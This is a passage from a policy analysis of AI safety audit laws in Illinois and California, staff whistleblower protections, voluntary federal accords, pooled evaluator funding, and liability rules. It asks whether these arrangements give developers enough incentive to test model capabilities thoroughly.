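Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and checks whether it has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires a company to describe how it tests models against its thresholds, but it sets no standard for elicitation. If a company commits in its framework to fine-tune each model until the score levels off, the auditor can check that it did so, but a commitment only to "significant effort", as in Anthropic's policy, leaves the auditor little to check. Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so vague commitments carry less legal risk.

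The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor could use this ban to ask whether a company had reasonable grounds for calling a model safe when its score was still rising by five points a week. The ban is probably the act's best basis for examining whether a company elicited a model's capabilities adequately, but the text doesn't mention elicitation, and an auditor might not read the ban so broadly.

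The auditor may see all materials it reasonably needs, though the company can forbid it from taking notes or making copies. The act does not mention running or fine-tuning the model. An auditor with only documents could tell that a team had departed from its plan, but not what a longer test would have shown.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But comparable safeguards did not prevent false reports in Gujarat's old system of pollution audits.

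The fines are small for companies of this size, at no more than $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. If the delay cost of 5 in the stopping rule stands for $10 million, the expected fine, which had to exceed 35 in the earlier calculation, would have to exceed $70 million.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Despite the headline, the laws focus on auditors and don't require AI developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, which developers may pay at market rates. AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register.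 According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, it also bars people from auditing work for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors' reports must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, so the main test is again whether it kept its own promises.

A designated organisation must show expertise in assessing risks and choosing methods, so it could judge elicitation if a developer asked it to. Newsom may want to give such organisations a larger role. On 18 September he ordered state officials to recommend, by 16 November, whether the organisations should work inside AI companies and verify the companies' risk assessments.

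SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could encourage useful audits, but it could also weaken the developer's own incentive to test. Suppose another week of testing costs 3 for the developer that loses nothing from a positive finding (C = 0). If it bears 20% of the harm, it gains 4 from the extra week and keeps testing. If a favourable audit cut its share to 10%, it would gain only 2 and would stop. The audit would need to be thorough enough to make up for the lost testing. An audit that found problems the developer then ignored might instead help the person suing.

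### Protection for staff

In Illinois, a developer may not punish staff who handle the risk of serious incidents for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A tester who thinks another month of fine-tuning might reveal a dangerous ability may lack reasonable cause, because nobody knows yet whether the danger exists. The tester has a stronger case if the company's framework promised the extra month, because breaking that promise would violate the act. A vague framework therefore weakens both the audit and the protection for staff.

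The act protects reports to state and federal authorities, to managers, and to certain colleagues who can investigate. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, or the auditor the act requires. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The channel would help a tester whom the launch team had ignored, but directors can do little with a complaint about elicitation unless someone explains it to them.

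Under California's SB 53, covered employees can sue over retaliation themselves and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This may be more useful to them than enforcement by the attorney general, because they need not wait for that office to act. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. The EU code lists not retaliating against people who inform the authorities only as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

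### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred a voluntary approach. Donald Trump said on 29 September 2026 that leading technology executives had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts this reliance on self-regulation with California's laws.

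The accord may have encouraged OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors, but it is voluntary, so a company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audits, because Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of state rules only if the federal rules require equivalent independent audits.

### A pooled fund for evaluators

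Under both the Illinois and California laws, the developer pays its own auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers instead contribute to a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid breaking competition law, and would set the qualifications for assessors. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

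If the fund assigns an evaluator and pays it a fixed fee, the evaluator does not lose d from a delayed launch or C from a positive finding, so neither should affect when it stops testing. It may still do too little work, because it earns the same fee for a careless test as for a careful one. The Gujarat reform dealt with this by re-checking readings, and a fund would need to pay for some re-tests too.

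Cost is not a strong objection. At a hypothetical $4 million per thorough fine-tuning test, one company's contribution would pay for two to 12 tests a year. A bigger weakness of a voluntary fund is that a company that dislikes its assessors could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money, but that would leave the fund dependent on the companies as a group. A compulsory levy would be safer. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, so it has a way to collect such a levy, though it doesn't use the money to pay auditors.

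The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors so they don't grow too close to a company, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems. Steady funding should attract more people over time. The EU exempts developers that can't find an evaluator, and the fund could make that exemption harder to claim by keeping qualified teams available.

Companies can also object that an outside evaluator from a fund might leak their secrets. Koivula and Tlaie propose secure test environments and encrypted analysis. For a fine-tuning test, the weights could stay on the developer's computers while the evaluator supplied the examples and decided when to stop. Companies have a fairer objection about delays to release if the evaluator starts only when the model is finished, but the evaluator could save much of that time by practising on earlier checkpoints.

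### Liability and the burden of proof

Making developers pay for more of the harm they cause would raise λ in the stopping rule. But no court can make a company pay more than it is worth. If the developer in the original example is worth only 40, its expected gain from another week of testing is at most 0.2 × (40 − 30) = 2, which is less than the 5 it loses from the delay, so it stops testing. Liability works better when the company could survive paying for the harm, and when the victims can prove that its model contributed.

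Insurance could make developers pay some of the cost of potential harm before it happens, because an insurer might charge less for a well-tested model. Koivula and Tlaie draw inspiration from an association that German entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure boilers after an explosion in 1865. An inspector that also insures the boiler pays when it misses a fault, so it has a good reason to look carefully. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI is harder to insure because one failure could cause losses around the world. An insurer that charged every developer the same premium would make things worse, since it would cover their losses without rewarding better tests.

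A more direct approach is to require developers to show that they tested hard enough. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulation require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the justification, and development would have to halt if they found it inadequate. A developer that stopped a test while the score was still rising could not justify the claim that elicitation was adequate, so stopping early would no longer lead to an early release.

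If applied strictly, the proposal could halt most frontier development. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify their elicitation when the danger is human misuse, but see no way to do so at present when the danger is a model acting on its own. A regulator could start more narrowly, with misuse and release decisions, and require the developer to show how the score changed with each additional week of fine-tuning.
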